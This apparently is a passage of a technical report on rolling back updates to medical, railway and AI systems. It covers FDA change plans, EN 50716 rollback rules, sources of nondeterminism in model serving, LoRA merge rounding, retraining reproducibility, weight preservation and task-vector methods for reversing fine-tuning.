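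The strength of this reply depends on the individual plan. A company can explain to the FDA why its device needs no special monitoring. If the FDA accepts that, the plan might contain strict tests before release and very little afterwards. However, the FDA has the legal power to require a company to notify the agency or users when a device does not work as the plan intended.

If a company uses one AI model to judge another's answers, and the judge helps to choose an update, its approval is weak evidence that the update is safe. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the PCCP guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update they select. Nobody has yet shown that this proposal is practical or beneficial.

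### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 per cent) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA didn't finalise its PCCP guidance until near the end of that year, so the figure is weak evidence of how companies responded to it.

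Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) also found in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* that most manufacturers of AI devices were not using the plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that the researchers consider this a missed opportunity to improve the devices.

It is much harder to find out how many plans provide for rollback. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary cover the planned changes, the testing, the performance requirements and how users will learn about updates. Its list does not include rollback criteria, so a company may have detailed criteria that only its staff and the FDA have seen.

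## Rollback and verification in railway standards

A company that follows the European standard for railway software must be able to return to the previous version whenever it installs a new one. The standard is *Railway Applications* (2023), better known as EN 50716, from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. It replaces EN 50128, which covered signalling, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains. National standards bodies have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw anything that conflicts with it. Companies may still reuse software developed under the older standards.

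The avionics and medical standards contain no rollback requirement. EN 50716 also discusses machine learning, mainly to explain why developers should be wary of it.

### Five integrity levels

EN 50716 grades software at five levels: Basic Integrity, the lowest, and safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. Engineers choose the level based on the whole system and the risk that a software failure would create in it. Software that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track is typically SIL 4.

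The level determines which techniques developers use. CENELEC's tables mark each technique at each level as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or leave the choice open. Impact analysis, for example, is recommended at Basic Integrity, highly recommended at SIL 1 and 2, and mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. Developers who replace a highly recommended technique with another must record their reasons.

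The level also affects who checks the work. At every level, a validator, who must not have designed or written the software, decides whether to agree to its release. From SIL 1 upwards, an independent assessor also judges whether the software is fit for its purpose. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator must not report to the project manager, so a manager with a deadline has less influence over the release decision.

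### What must be ready before an update

Clause 9.1.4.10 requires a company to have a rollback procedure available whenever it installs a new release, meaning the "capability to return to the previous release". The clause is one sentence long and does not distinguish between integrity levels. CENELEC does not specify how fast the rollback must be, who may order it or whether anyone has to try it beforehand. A company could comply with a procedure that nobody has ever used, so a rehearsal on a test train would be a sensible addition.

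The surrounding clauses make the procedure workable. Suppose an operator is installing release 5 of its door-control software on a fleet of 60 trains. After it updates 40 of them, drivers report that some doors unlock slowly, and the operator decides to go back to release 4.

It first needs a copy of release 4. Before delivering any release, the supplier must record the release's baseline, and it must be able to reproduce the release throughout that baseline's life (9.1.4.3). The baseline contains the source code, program files, configuration files, installation scripts, documents, and details of the compilers and operating systems. The supplier also keeps the development tools, test data and supporting hardware under configuration control, so it can rebuild release 4 as well as copy it.

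The operator then has to know which trains to change. Under clause 9.1.4.14, the supplier must be able to trace the deployed software to each installation. CENELEC notes that this is especially important when a critical fault needs correcting in more than one place. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable list of where the model is deployed.

While the work goes on, some trains will have release 4 and others release 5. The operator might couple one of each, and their door systems would have to exchange commands. If a company cannot avoid having different versions of a component side by side, clause 9.1.4.9 requires it to ensure that this causes no harm. If the company replaces a system's components one at a time, the software should also block incompatible combinations. Clause 9.1.4.8 highly recommends this at SIL 3 and 4 and recommends it at SIL 1 and 2.

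The software must identify itself while technicians load it and afterwards (9.1.4.11). It should give the product's identity and the versions of the program and any configuration data. The deployment record includes the technicians' check as evidence that they loaded the intended release (9.1.4.13). The package must also include protection against storage and transfer errors, which serves the same purpose as the CRC in avionics.

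Data can spoil a rollback even if technicians load the right program. Railway suppliers often write generic software and adapt it to each installation with application data. In a door controller, the data might set how long a warning sounds before the doors close. Suppose release 4 reads that setting in seconds and release 5 reads it in tenths of a second, so technicians changed it from 3 to 30 during the update. If they then restore release 4 without changing the setting back, the warning will last 30 seconds instead of 3. Clause 9.1.4.9 allows a company to install amended generic software only after it has either established that the software works with the existing data or revised the data. A careful company would make the same check before a rollback.

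### Whether a rollback needs new tests

Clause 9.2 covers maintenance and applies to every change, however small. Before starting work, the supplier decides whether the change is major or minor and submits its reasons to the validator and, from SIL 1 upwards, to the assessor. Even a minor change needs a change record, which includes an analysis of how the change affects the hardware, software, users and surroundings of the system. The record also covers regression testing and revalidation (rechecking that the software suits its intended use) to the extent the integrity level requires. After an impact analysis, engineers may reverify only the changed components, all the affected components, or the complete system.

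It is unclear whether reinstalling release 4 counts as such a change. CENELEC defines maintenance as modifying software to remove faults, adapt it to a new environment or improve its performance, and reinstalling release 4 does not modify it. Reinstallation better fits the definition of deployment, which is transferring, installing and activating a baseline, and the rollback clause is in the part of the standard on deployment. On this reading, the company has to load the old release, identify it and record the result, but can rely on the earlier validation.

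The opposite reading, that a rollback is a change, is also reasonable. The software on the train has changed, and the operator changed it to remove a fault. Clause 9.2 applies to "all changes", and CENELEC neither defines that phrase nor exempts a return to a validated release.

Some duties apply on either reading. The slow doors are a reported problem, so the supplier must analyse their effect on safety. While it investigates, it must also take precautions in proportion to the risk, and a rollback could be one of them. But the rollback clause covers only the previous release, so it doesn't help a company that wants to return to release 3.

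EN 50716 also leaves a gap for older systems, because it is not retrospective and only clause 9.2 applies to minor changes to them. A company making such a change must meet all the duties on changes, but it is not strictly required to prepare a rollback.

A supplier can avoid most of this uncertainty by analysing the rollback together with the update. If the impact analysis for release 5 also covers a return to release 4, with the data and hardware that the trains will have by then, the assessor can examine the results before anyone needs to roll back.

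### How EN 50716 treats machine learning

Table A.3, which lists techniques for designing software, marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity. Developers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they record their reasons in the quality assurance plan or a document it refers to, but they also have to persuade the assessor. CENELEC has approved certain combinations of techniques that an assessor must accept, but none includes machine learning.

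The same table marks "backward recovery" as not recommended at SIL 1 to 4, but this technique is different from rolling back a release. A program that uses backward recovery saves its internal state frequently while it runs. When it detects a fault, it returns to a saved state and carries on, and the installed release stays the same. CENELEC calls the points at which the program saves its state "checkpoints", which are different from the saved copies of a model's weights, also called checkpoints in machine learning.

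Annex C.3, which is non-binding guidance, explains the caution about machine learning. Developers can use conventional methods to write the training program and the program that runs the model, but the trained result is difficult. CENELEC names four challenges and is not confident that methods that exist or are under development can overcome them.

The training images for a model that reads trackside signals from a camera have to cover enough situations that the train is very unlikely to meet one they leave out, such as a signal half covered in snow. Engineers verifying the trained model face the same problem with test coverage as in avionics. Validation is difficult because the model's main advantage is its ability to handle situations nobody specified, so the validator has no complete description of what the model should do. The last challenge is adversarial inputs, which are images altered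 slightly to make the model give a completely different answer.

If a company restores earlier weights, it also brings back any gaps in the earlier training data.

A draft amendment of April 2026, available in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, keeps the four challenges and adds no technical requirements. According to EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a page from the Estonian standards body, the working group wanted to clear up misunderstandings but considered standards for AI in safety-critical systems too immature to justify less restrictive rules. CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to respond, and iTeh Standards lists April 2027 as the publication date.

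One of the draft's additions would help with rollback. It advises suppliers to record the versions of any AI models used to write code or tests, and suggests keeping local copies. The provider of an online tool may change the model behind it at any time, and a supplier might then be unable to reproduce an old release because the version that helped to make it no longer exists.

### Whether weights are application data

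A model's weights, like the door controller's settings, are numbers that engineers can store separately from a generic program, and the program works properly only with numbers that suit it. If weights counted as application data, the rules on deployment, rollback and maintenance would still apply, because clause 8 extends them to such data.

Those rules would be useful for models. A company restoring old weights would have to check that they work with the current program. In the signal-reading system, for example, a newer program might adjust the brightness of each camera image before passing it to the model. The old weights could then load without an error and still give worse answers.

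Model weights are harder to verify than application data. Application data record details of a particular installation, such as the position of a signal or the time a door waits before closing, and an engineer can check each value against a plan or a requirement. No fact about the railway determines the correct value of a single weight. For application data, CENELEC makes functional testing mandatory at every level and highly recommends formal proof of correctness at SIL 3 and 4. A proof that a set of weights is correct would require a precise statement of what the model should do, and developers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot write one.

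The generic program also determines much less of a learned system's behavior. Door software contains the rules for opening and closing doors, and engineers can verify those rules before they know the settings for a particular train. The program that runs a neural network contains hardly any rules about signals, so almost everything it does with an image depends on the weights.

The wording of EN 50716 favours treating weights as software. A note in clause 8 distinguishes application data from application software, which determines how a system responds to its inputs and must meet the full requirements for software development. Weights fit this description of application software well. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2012), the text of the older EN 50128, covered "application data or algorithms" in one clause, and EN 50716 removed algorithms from that clause.

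The warning in Table A.3 applies to a model that reads signals on a moving train, even if the supplier calls the weights "data". The draft amendment states that the table is not directly applicable to producing application data, but it also states that the table is for designing functions that operate at run time, and such a model is one of them.

### Attempts to certify learned components

Railways have no established way to certify a learned component. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) calls this a major barrier and attributes it to the models being non-deterministic and hard to interpret. Non-determinism is a weaker reason when a model's weights and hardware are both fixed. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for railway standards on AI and considers the aerospace and car industries more advanced. However, EASA's AI rules for aviation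 are still proposals.

Deutsche Bahn wants software to take over part of its inspectors' work by finding defects, such as torn cables, in photographs that a robot takes of the underside of trains. The software development standard EN 50716 does not formally cover the robot, which is neither a signalling system nor on board a train. According to Walter and Hegemann (2025), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, the railway's safety department considers the robot comparable to such systems because it works like a sensor that checks the train at fixed intervals of distance. They therefore propose using the standard to develop the software.

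The standard was not enough for the trained model. EU Regulation 402/2013 lets railways show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Walter and Hegemann found no code of practice that covered the whole task and no similar system with long experience in service. They therefore had to estimate the risk explicitly, and they drew up safety requirements with a research institute. These cover the training data, testing, deployment and monitoring, and include records for reproducing results and a plan for managing changes.

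Another approach is to rely less on the model. In a slide presentation, CLEARSY (2026) proposes training it to give results that a separate safety controller can check against the original inputs. A model that looks for obstacles might have to supply measurements showing that the track is clear, and the train would brake if the controller could not confirm them. The SIL would apply to the controller. This could also simplify a rollback, because the company could restore older weights without changing the controller, provided the older model gives its results in the same form. The approach only suits tasks whose results a simpler program can check.

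A company choosing between an old model and a new one also has to consider how the train responds to each output. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, 2024), written from the perspective of the French rail safety authority, EPSF, gives a simplified example. A train brakes for a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, but speeds up to the permitted maximum when it detects smoke. The train still brakes if it mistakes a person for a tree, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. Regression tests should therefore separately count the negative flips that change the train's response.

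EPSF also wants investigators to be able to reproduce what a model did in an accident, which requires the recorded inputs and the model as it was at the time. Technicians who roll back a train after an accident should therefore keep the release they remove and a record of when it was running. If they overwrite the only copy, investigators may never find out whether the model contributed to the accident. Boucault and colleagues leave open whether freezing the model before it enters service is necessary or sufficient for reproducing what it did in an accident, and whether the existing process for approving changes to the railway is adequate for learned systems.

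## What putting the old weights back restores

A developer who has kept a checkpoint can restore it as exactly as an airline can restore an old program. The checkpoint is an ordinary file, and before storing it the developer can calculate its cryptographic hash, a short code that depends on every bit in the file. If the stored copy still gives the same code a year later, it has not changed. Avionics engineers use a CRC to detect accidental changes, but an attacker can alter a file so that its CRC still matches. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern cryptographic hash.

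The weights of most deployed models stay fixed while people use them, so putting the old file back removes every change that fine-tuning made, including effects that nobody noticed. The developer can undo the damage without understanding it, whereas further training aimed at reversing the damage might not remove all of it. This is the best argument for treating a model rollback like a rollback of ordinary software. The old test results also become valid again if the model runs in the same system in which the developer tested it, though that condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

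### What else determines the answers

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, a paper on serving language models, write the output of a model as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here y is the output, x is the prompt, and s is the seed, the starting value for any random choices. M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, which includes the serving software and the type of GPU, the chip that runs most large models. T is a set of tuning values specific to the researchers' system, and B is the batch, mainly the other requests that the machine is processing at the same time. Restoring a checkpoint brings back only the weights in M.

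In a working chatbot, the input x also contains much more than the user's question, and other components check or alter the model's input and output. An update can change any of the parts below along with the weights.

| Part | What it does | How it can clash with older weights |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The developer may have written it to correct habits that only the newer model has |
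| Tokenizer | Cuts text into numbered pieces, called tokens | The same number may stand for a different piece of text |
| Adapter | Adds a fine-tuning change to the base model | The developer may have trained it on the newer base model |
| Retrieval index | Lets the system find documents for the model to read | An older search component may not be able to use it |
| Stored user memory | Carries facts and preferences over from past conversations | The newer model may have written notes that the older one misreads |
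| Safety filters | Block some requests and answers | The developer may have tuned them to the newer model's typical failures |
| Decoding settings | Control how the system picks each next token | Settings that suit the newer model may make the older one erratic |
| Numerical kernels | Carry out the arithmetic on the GPU | Newer kernels may round sums differently |

If an update changed the weights and all eight of these parts, each of the nine can be in its old or new version, which makes 512 combinations. The developer has probably tested only the all-old and all-new combinations, so restoring the weights alone would probably produce an untested one.

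Some of those combinations would work well enough, but a mismatched retrieval index could ruin the answers. To make documents searchable, a separate model called an encoder turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The system also turns the user's question into a vector and fetches the documents whose vectors are closest to it. Real vectors usually contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose these have two. The old encoder gives texts about refunds the vector (1, 0) and texts about deliveries (0, 1), and the new encoder does the reverse.

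A company re-encodes its documents with the new encoder, finds a fault in the update, and restores the old language model and encoder but forgets to restore the index. A customer then asks about a refund. The old encoder turns the question into (1, 0), but the new index has delivery documents at that position, so the old model answers from those. No error message appears, because both encoders produce two numbers. If the new encoder produced three, the search would fail and somebody would notice.

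The company could instead keep both the new encoder and the new index. The search would then work, but the old model would receive different passages from those it was tested with, and perhaps more text than it can process at once.

OpenAI faced a simpler case during the GPT-4o rollback. It had already changed the system prompt, so its engineers also had to decide which prompt to give the restored model.

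### Why identical weights can give different answers

Suppose the developer restores every file correctly. The old model may still not repeat its old answers word for word.

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random. A developer can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. The same weights and prompt should then always give the same answer, but in practice they often don't.

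The underlying cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Many models use a number format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078125 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1.0 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078125. If it starts from 1.0, each small number is less than half the gap and is rounded away, so the total stays at 1.0.

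Such differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one run by Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so it wrote "have" instead. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the two answers can differ considerably.

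Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to thread scheduling, the way a GPU times its many parallel calculations. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for models that are answering users. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got an identical result every time. It attributes the changes to batching instead. A server processes several users' requests together, and to keep the chip busy it may divide up the sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. The order of additions within one person's request then depends on how many other people are using the service.

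Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. This result makes batching the more convincing explanation. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues also fit that explanation, since they varied the batch size as well as the hardware.

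Most of these differences in output are harmless, but some change a test score. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on a server altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 settings. The two models that do not reason at length varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. When they repeated the test in a 32-bit number format, which rounds much more finely, the variation on those problems disappeared for all four models.

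The old release varied in the same way before the update, so a restored model that varies as much as it used to is behaving normally. But the variation makes the rollback harder to verify. If an engineer sends the restored model last month's test questions and gets some different answers, they can't tell at once whether the cause is rounding or a component someone forgot to restore, such as the tokenizer. The engineer has to repeat the tests many times and compare the averages, or make the system's answers repeatable.

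### What repeatable answers cost

Batch-invariant kernels slow a system down because they rule out some ways of dividing the work. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how engineers built the method into SGLang, a program for serving models, and slowed it by about 34 per cent on average. They recommended the kernels mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

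A provider can't easily offer repeatable answers only to the customers who want them. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request for repeatable answers forces its whole batch onto slower kernels, which in one test cut tokens per second by 56 per cent.

The overhead of making output repeatable has been falling. The Chinese developer DeepSeek designed batch-invariant kernels for its own model and claims in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that they add very little overhead. Xin and colleagues kept many of the fast kernels and held constant only the values that decide which kernel runs. On two models, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, whereas the existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The output of image generators also depends on the batch, but *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known evaluation of a comparable fix for them.

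These methods make answers repeatable only while the serving software and hardware stay the same. If a provider upgrades its kernels between a release and a rollback, the restored model may round differently from before, and the provider can't tell from the code whether it will. Xin and colleagues had to run the kernels to learn which would agree. They found that 18 configurations of one kernel gave identical results on one model, while in another case changing a single setting altered 31 of 32 output values.

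### Removing an adapter

Developers who fine-tune with an adapter can often roll back without reloading the base model. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA, changes a matrix of weights W according to the formula

W' = W + BA

Training changes only B and A, two matrices much thinner than W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as W, but their product BA is the same size as W, so the system can add it to W.

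If the developer keeps the adapter separate, the system multiplies the input by W, multiplies it separately by A and then B, and adds the two results. Because W never changes, switching off the second calculation removes the fine-tuning and restores the base model exactly.

Keeping the adapter apart costs a little time on every token, so developers often merge it. They calculate W + BA once and store the result in place of W. It seems that they could later subtract BA and recover W, but rounding can prevent this. Take a single weight of 1.0, to which the adapter adds 0.003, and store the results in bfloat16:

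1. The exact sum is 1.003. The nearest available values are 1.0 and 1.0078125, so the merged weight rounds to 1.0.
2. The developer subtracts 0.003, which gives 0.997. Just below 1 the available values are closer together, and the nearest is 0.99609375.

Subtracting a merged adapter can fail to restore the original weights. In one example, a weight started at 1.0 and ended at 0.99609375. Rounding erased the adapter's change when the developer merged it, so subtracting that change later pushed the weight below its original value. The resulting error of about 0.0039 is larger than the change the developer was trying to undo. Such errors can affect many weights at once, and nobody has tested the resulting model.

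If the developer had stored the merged weight in a 32-bit format, the subtraction would have given almost exactly 1.0, and rounding that to bfloat16 would have restored the original value. But the 32-bit file takes up twice as much space, and very small weights can still lose digits when the adapter's change is much larger. Keeping the original base model and reloading it is safer.

### Why retraining seldom replaces a lost checkpoint

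A software company that loses a program file can often rebuild it exactly from its baseline, as railway suppliers must be able to do. Rebuilding a model's weights exactly would require many more inputs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the training code, the data, the hyperparameters, the random numbers the computers drew, the software tools and the hardware. Even a developer who publishes every component can't promise that someone else will get the same weights. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI requires only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

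Rounding is again part of the reason, and it matters more in training than in use because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference can grow. Thread scheduling also contributes because, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, the calculations that determine each weight's change often add numbers in whatever order the processors deliver them.

*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small network 1,000 times to sort scientific papers by subject. They used identical inputs and the same kind of machine, and let only one operation vary its order of addition, but no two runs produced the same weights. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reported a similar result for another type of network. With everything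 else held constant, the weights of different GPU runs diverged within 100 steps, while runs on ordinary processors had identical weights after 10,000 steps.

Models with different weights can perform about equally well on average and still differ on individual cases. The 1,000 paper-sorting networks had similar loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and repeated runs of a language model in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) differed by no more than about 0.02 nats (the unit of loss) when training was stable. But according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of GPU can be about equally accurate and still make very different predictions. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that variation in low-level software libraries could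 make models differ as much as starting each one from entirely different random weights.

Retraining may reproduce larger models somewhat more closely than smaller ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained models that differed only in their random seed and compared their predictions of the next token. Late in training, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was also weaker on rare words and on content words such as nouns than on common words such as "the". A hospital that retrained a lost model might therefore get one that uses the same grammar but gives different advice about an unusual drug.

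So a retrained model is a new release that needs its own verification, even if its developer followed the old recipe exactly.

The strongest objection is that developers can make training deterministic if they accept slower training, at least when they keep the same hardware, software and data. Forcing the paper-sorting network to add numbers in a fixed order removed the variation, but increased training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds. LMSYS obtained identical curves from two separate reinforcement-learning runs of an eight-billion-parameter model after changing several settings in the training software. DeepSeek designed its kernels so that it could reproduce its training. But this doesn't make retraining a sensible backup. Someone who has lost a checkpoint would have to pay for the whole training run again, and would need to have made the original run deterministic, whereas copying the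 file costs very little.

*The learner who does not learn* (2026), a small study, trained adapters for a tutoring model without fixing the random seed, so nobody can repeat the training exactly. Restoring the original adapters therefore depends on the saved files, which the paper says reproduce every reported analysis exactly. Part of that claim assumes that always choosing the most probable token makes a model deterministic. That assumption is safe only with the same hardware, software and batches.

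### What to archive together

To restore a release, a developer needs the weights and the matching version of nearly everything in the table above, saved under one release number. The weights should include the unmerged base model and any adapter. To preserve the kernels, keeping a complete copy of the serving software is safer than noting its version, and the developer should also record the type and number of GPUs. It would also help to store a few hundred test prompts with the old release's answers, produced with batch-invariant kernels. After a rollback, an engineer could run the same prompts in the same way, and any difference would suggest that some part had not been restored.

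User memory is an exception, because restoring last month's copy would delete everything users have saved since. The developer has to leave the current memory in place and check that the old model can read it, or use Hilton's method and first release a version of the old system that accepts both formats.

The Australian Government's technical standard makes part of this compulsory for its agencies. They "must" keep models, data and training settings under version control, date any change in the data and record who approved what. They "should", but don't have to, store enough for a rollback and use a commit hash, an identifier that version-control software calculates from the contents of files. The government suggests recording a single hash for all elements of the system in the audit log. An investigator could then see which combination produced a particular decision, even if a partial rollback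 had created that combination by accident.

The standard gives more detail on how an agency made a model than on how it runs one. It doesn't name the system prompt, tokenizer, decoding settings or kernels. But agencies must also document the state of the system from end to end, and a careful agency would take that to include them. The version-control requirement exempts third-party software products, which other controls cover. An agency that uses a hosted model couldn't archive the weights anyway.

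The Australian Government covers the rollback itself in a separate statement, where it recommends but does not require that agencies return automatically to the last stable version, plan rollbacks to limit damage to data, and check that a service is healthy before sending it any traffic. This check might catch an index that the encoder can't read at all, but probably not one that returns the wrong documents.

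### How long developers keep old weights

Users of hosted models depend on the provider to keep old versions. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of all the models it has released publicly, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, some users' attachment to particular models and, more speculatively, the models' own welfare. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this was more than he had seen from any other AI company.

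Anthropic promises to keep the weights of each retired model and a report on it, which rules out losing weights that retraining couldn't recreate. But the promise isn't a rollback plan. It doesn't mention system prompts, filters or serving software, though Anthropic may well keep those too. It also doesn't mean that users will have access to the preserved models. Anthropic explains that it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

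Anthropic has so far made one exception to its practice of withdrawing retired models from use. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to programmers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not committed to doing the same for every later model, so a customer whose product depends on a retired version may have no way to use it even though the weights still exist.

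## Experiments on reversing fine-tuning without the old weights

A developer can reverse fine-tuning by loading the old checkpoint, but sometimes the checkpoint isn't available. The developer may have lost the file, or a company may have received a fine-tuned model from a supplier that kept the original. In other cases the checkpoint is available but predates later updates that the developer wants to keep. For example, a bank might update its customer-service model in spring, summer and autumn, then discover in winter that the spring update used data it had no right to use. Restoring the checkpoint from before spring would also remove the summer and autumn updates.

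### Why one old update is hard to remove

Take a model with only two weights, a and b, which turns an input x into

y = a·b·x

Suppose a model computes y = abx, and both weights, a and b, start at 1, so y = x. Update 1 sets a to 2, which gives y = 2x. Update 2, trained on top of update 1, sets b to 3, which gives y = 6x, and the developer tests and approves this version. The developer then finds a fault in update 1 and sets a back to 1. The model now gives y = 3x, which matches neither the original model nor the version that passed the tests.

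Writing the weights as a = 1 + p and b = 1 + q shows what went wrong:

y = (1 + p + q + pq)·x

Here p is 1 and q is 2, so the four terms are 1, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 6. The last term, pq, exists only because the developer made both updates. Resetting a removes both p and pq.

The right result also depends on what the developer meant update 2 to do, which the weights do not record. If the developer meant to triple the output, 3x is correct. If they meant to reach 6x, they would have set b to 6 had they never made update 1, so the correct result is 6x.

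A programmer who reverts an old commit, a recorded change to source code, can run into the same problem, because later code may depend on that change. But if later commits altered the same lines, version-control software stops and shows the conflict. The programmer can then read both versions, decide what the combined code should do and write a test for it. The software misses some conflicts, but the programmer can still search for code that uses the part they removed. Subtracting one set of weights from another always gives a result, with no warning of a conflict, and nobody can read the new weights to see whether they make sense.

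*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) examined methods that try to remove the influence of some training data by using only that data. In real models, the result depended on the order of the model's earlier training stages. A method that ignores this order therefore can't always produce the model that the developer would have got by training without the data.

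The cleanest solution for the bank is to return to the checkpoint from before spring and repeat the summer and autumn updates. This requires the old checkpoint and the later training data. The bank would also need to verify the result, as with any retrained model.

### Subtracting the change

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated a fine-tuning change as something a developer can add or subtract. They defined a task vector τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained weights, and edited a model's weights θ with the formula

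θ_new = θ + λτ

Subtracting all of τ from the fine-tuned model returns the pre-trained model, apart from rounding error. Ilharco and colleagues instead subtracted τ, scaled by λ, from the pre-trained model to make it worse at the task than it was before fine-tuning. They chose λ by testing on held-out data.

On eight image-recognition tasks, this reduced the average accuracy of their largest model from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test used as a control, fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the change from the original. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Training the model directly to get worse at producing toxic comments eliminated toxic outputs but left it unable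 to predict ordinary text.

The method does not help a developer who has lost the old weights, because computing τ requires them. A developer who saved τ separately could use the method, but these experiments don't test the bank's problem, because they subtracted τ from the model that fine-tuning started from, with no later update in between.

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal (at right angles to each other), so subtracting one might leave the others mostly unaffected. The vectors overlapped most for similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. However, orthogonality does not guarantee that one update can be removed without affecting another. In the two-weight model, update 1 changes only a and update 2 changes only b, so the changes are exactly orthogonal, but removing update 1 still alters the effect of update 2.

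*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that subtracting a task vector can remove one task from a simplified language-model architecture when the tasks are unrelated or contradict each other. The proof covers tasks much simpler than customer service, in which the model sorts inputs into two groups by a single distinguishing pattern.

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) transferred task changes from one image model to another and subtracted them there. Across 240 combinations, full-strength subtraction lowered accuracy by 35.2 percentage points on the target task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on two control tests. Half-strength subtraction lowered target accuracy by 23.0 points and control accuracy by only 1.0 and 1.7. Beyond full strength, the edit stopped being selective, and near complete erasure, removing the last eight points of target accuracy lowered accuracy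 on a control test by 25 points. A developer can therefore weaken an unwanted skill with little effect on other skills, but removing the last of it damages them much more.

A developer may also want to keep an update and repair only the abilities it damaged. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) broke down the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights into components and filtered out those they considered harmful residue. Of the methods they compared, this one best balanced recovering old abilities with keeping new ones across 14 combinations of model and task. It also restored safety behaviour that harmless fine-tuning had weakened. Like task arithmetic, it needs the original checkpoint.

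*HyperRepair* (2026) describes a network that uses a fine-tuned model's internal activity to generate a small add-on that corrects the model. On subjects not covered in the network's training, the repaired models reached 93.4 per cent of the original models' general score and kept 99.5 per cent of the fine-tuned models' score in their specialist field. This is forward repair, because the fine-tuning stays in the weights and the add-on compensates for it.

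### Recovering the original weights from several tuned versions

A company that has lost its base model may still have several versions fine-tuned from it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that these can be enough if the company used LoRA adapters and merged them into the weights. (If the adapters are still separate, switching them off restores the base model exactly.)

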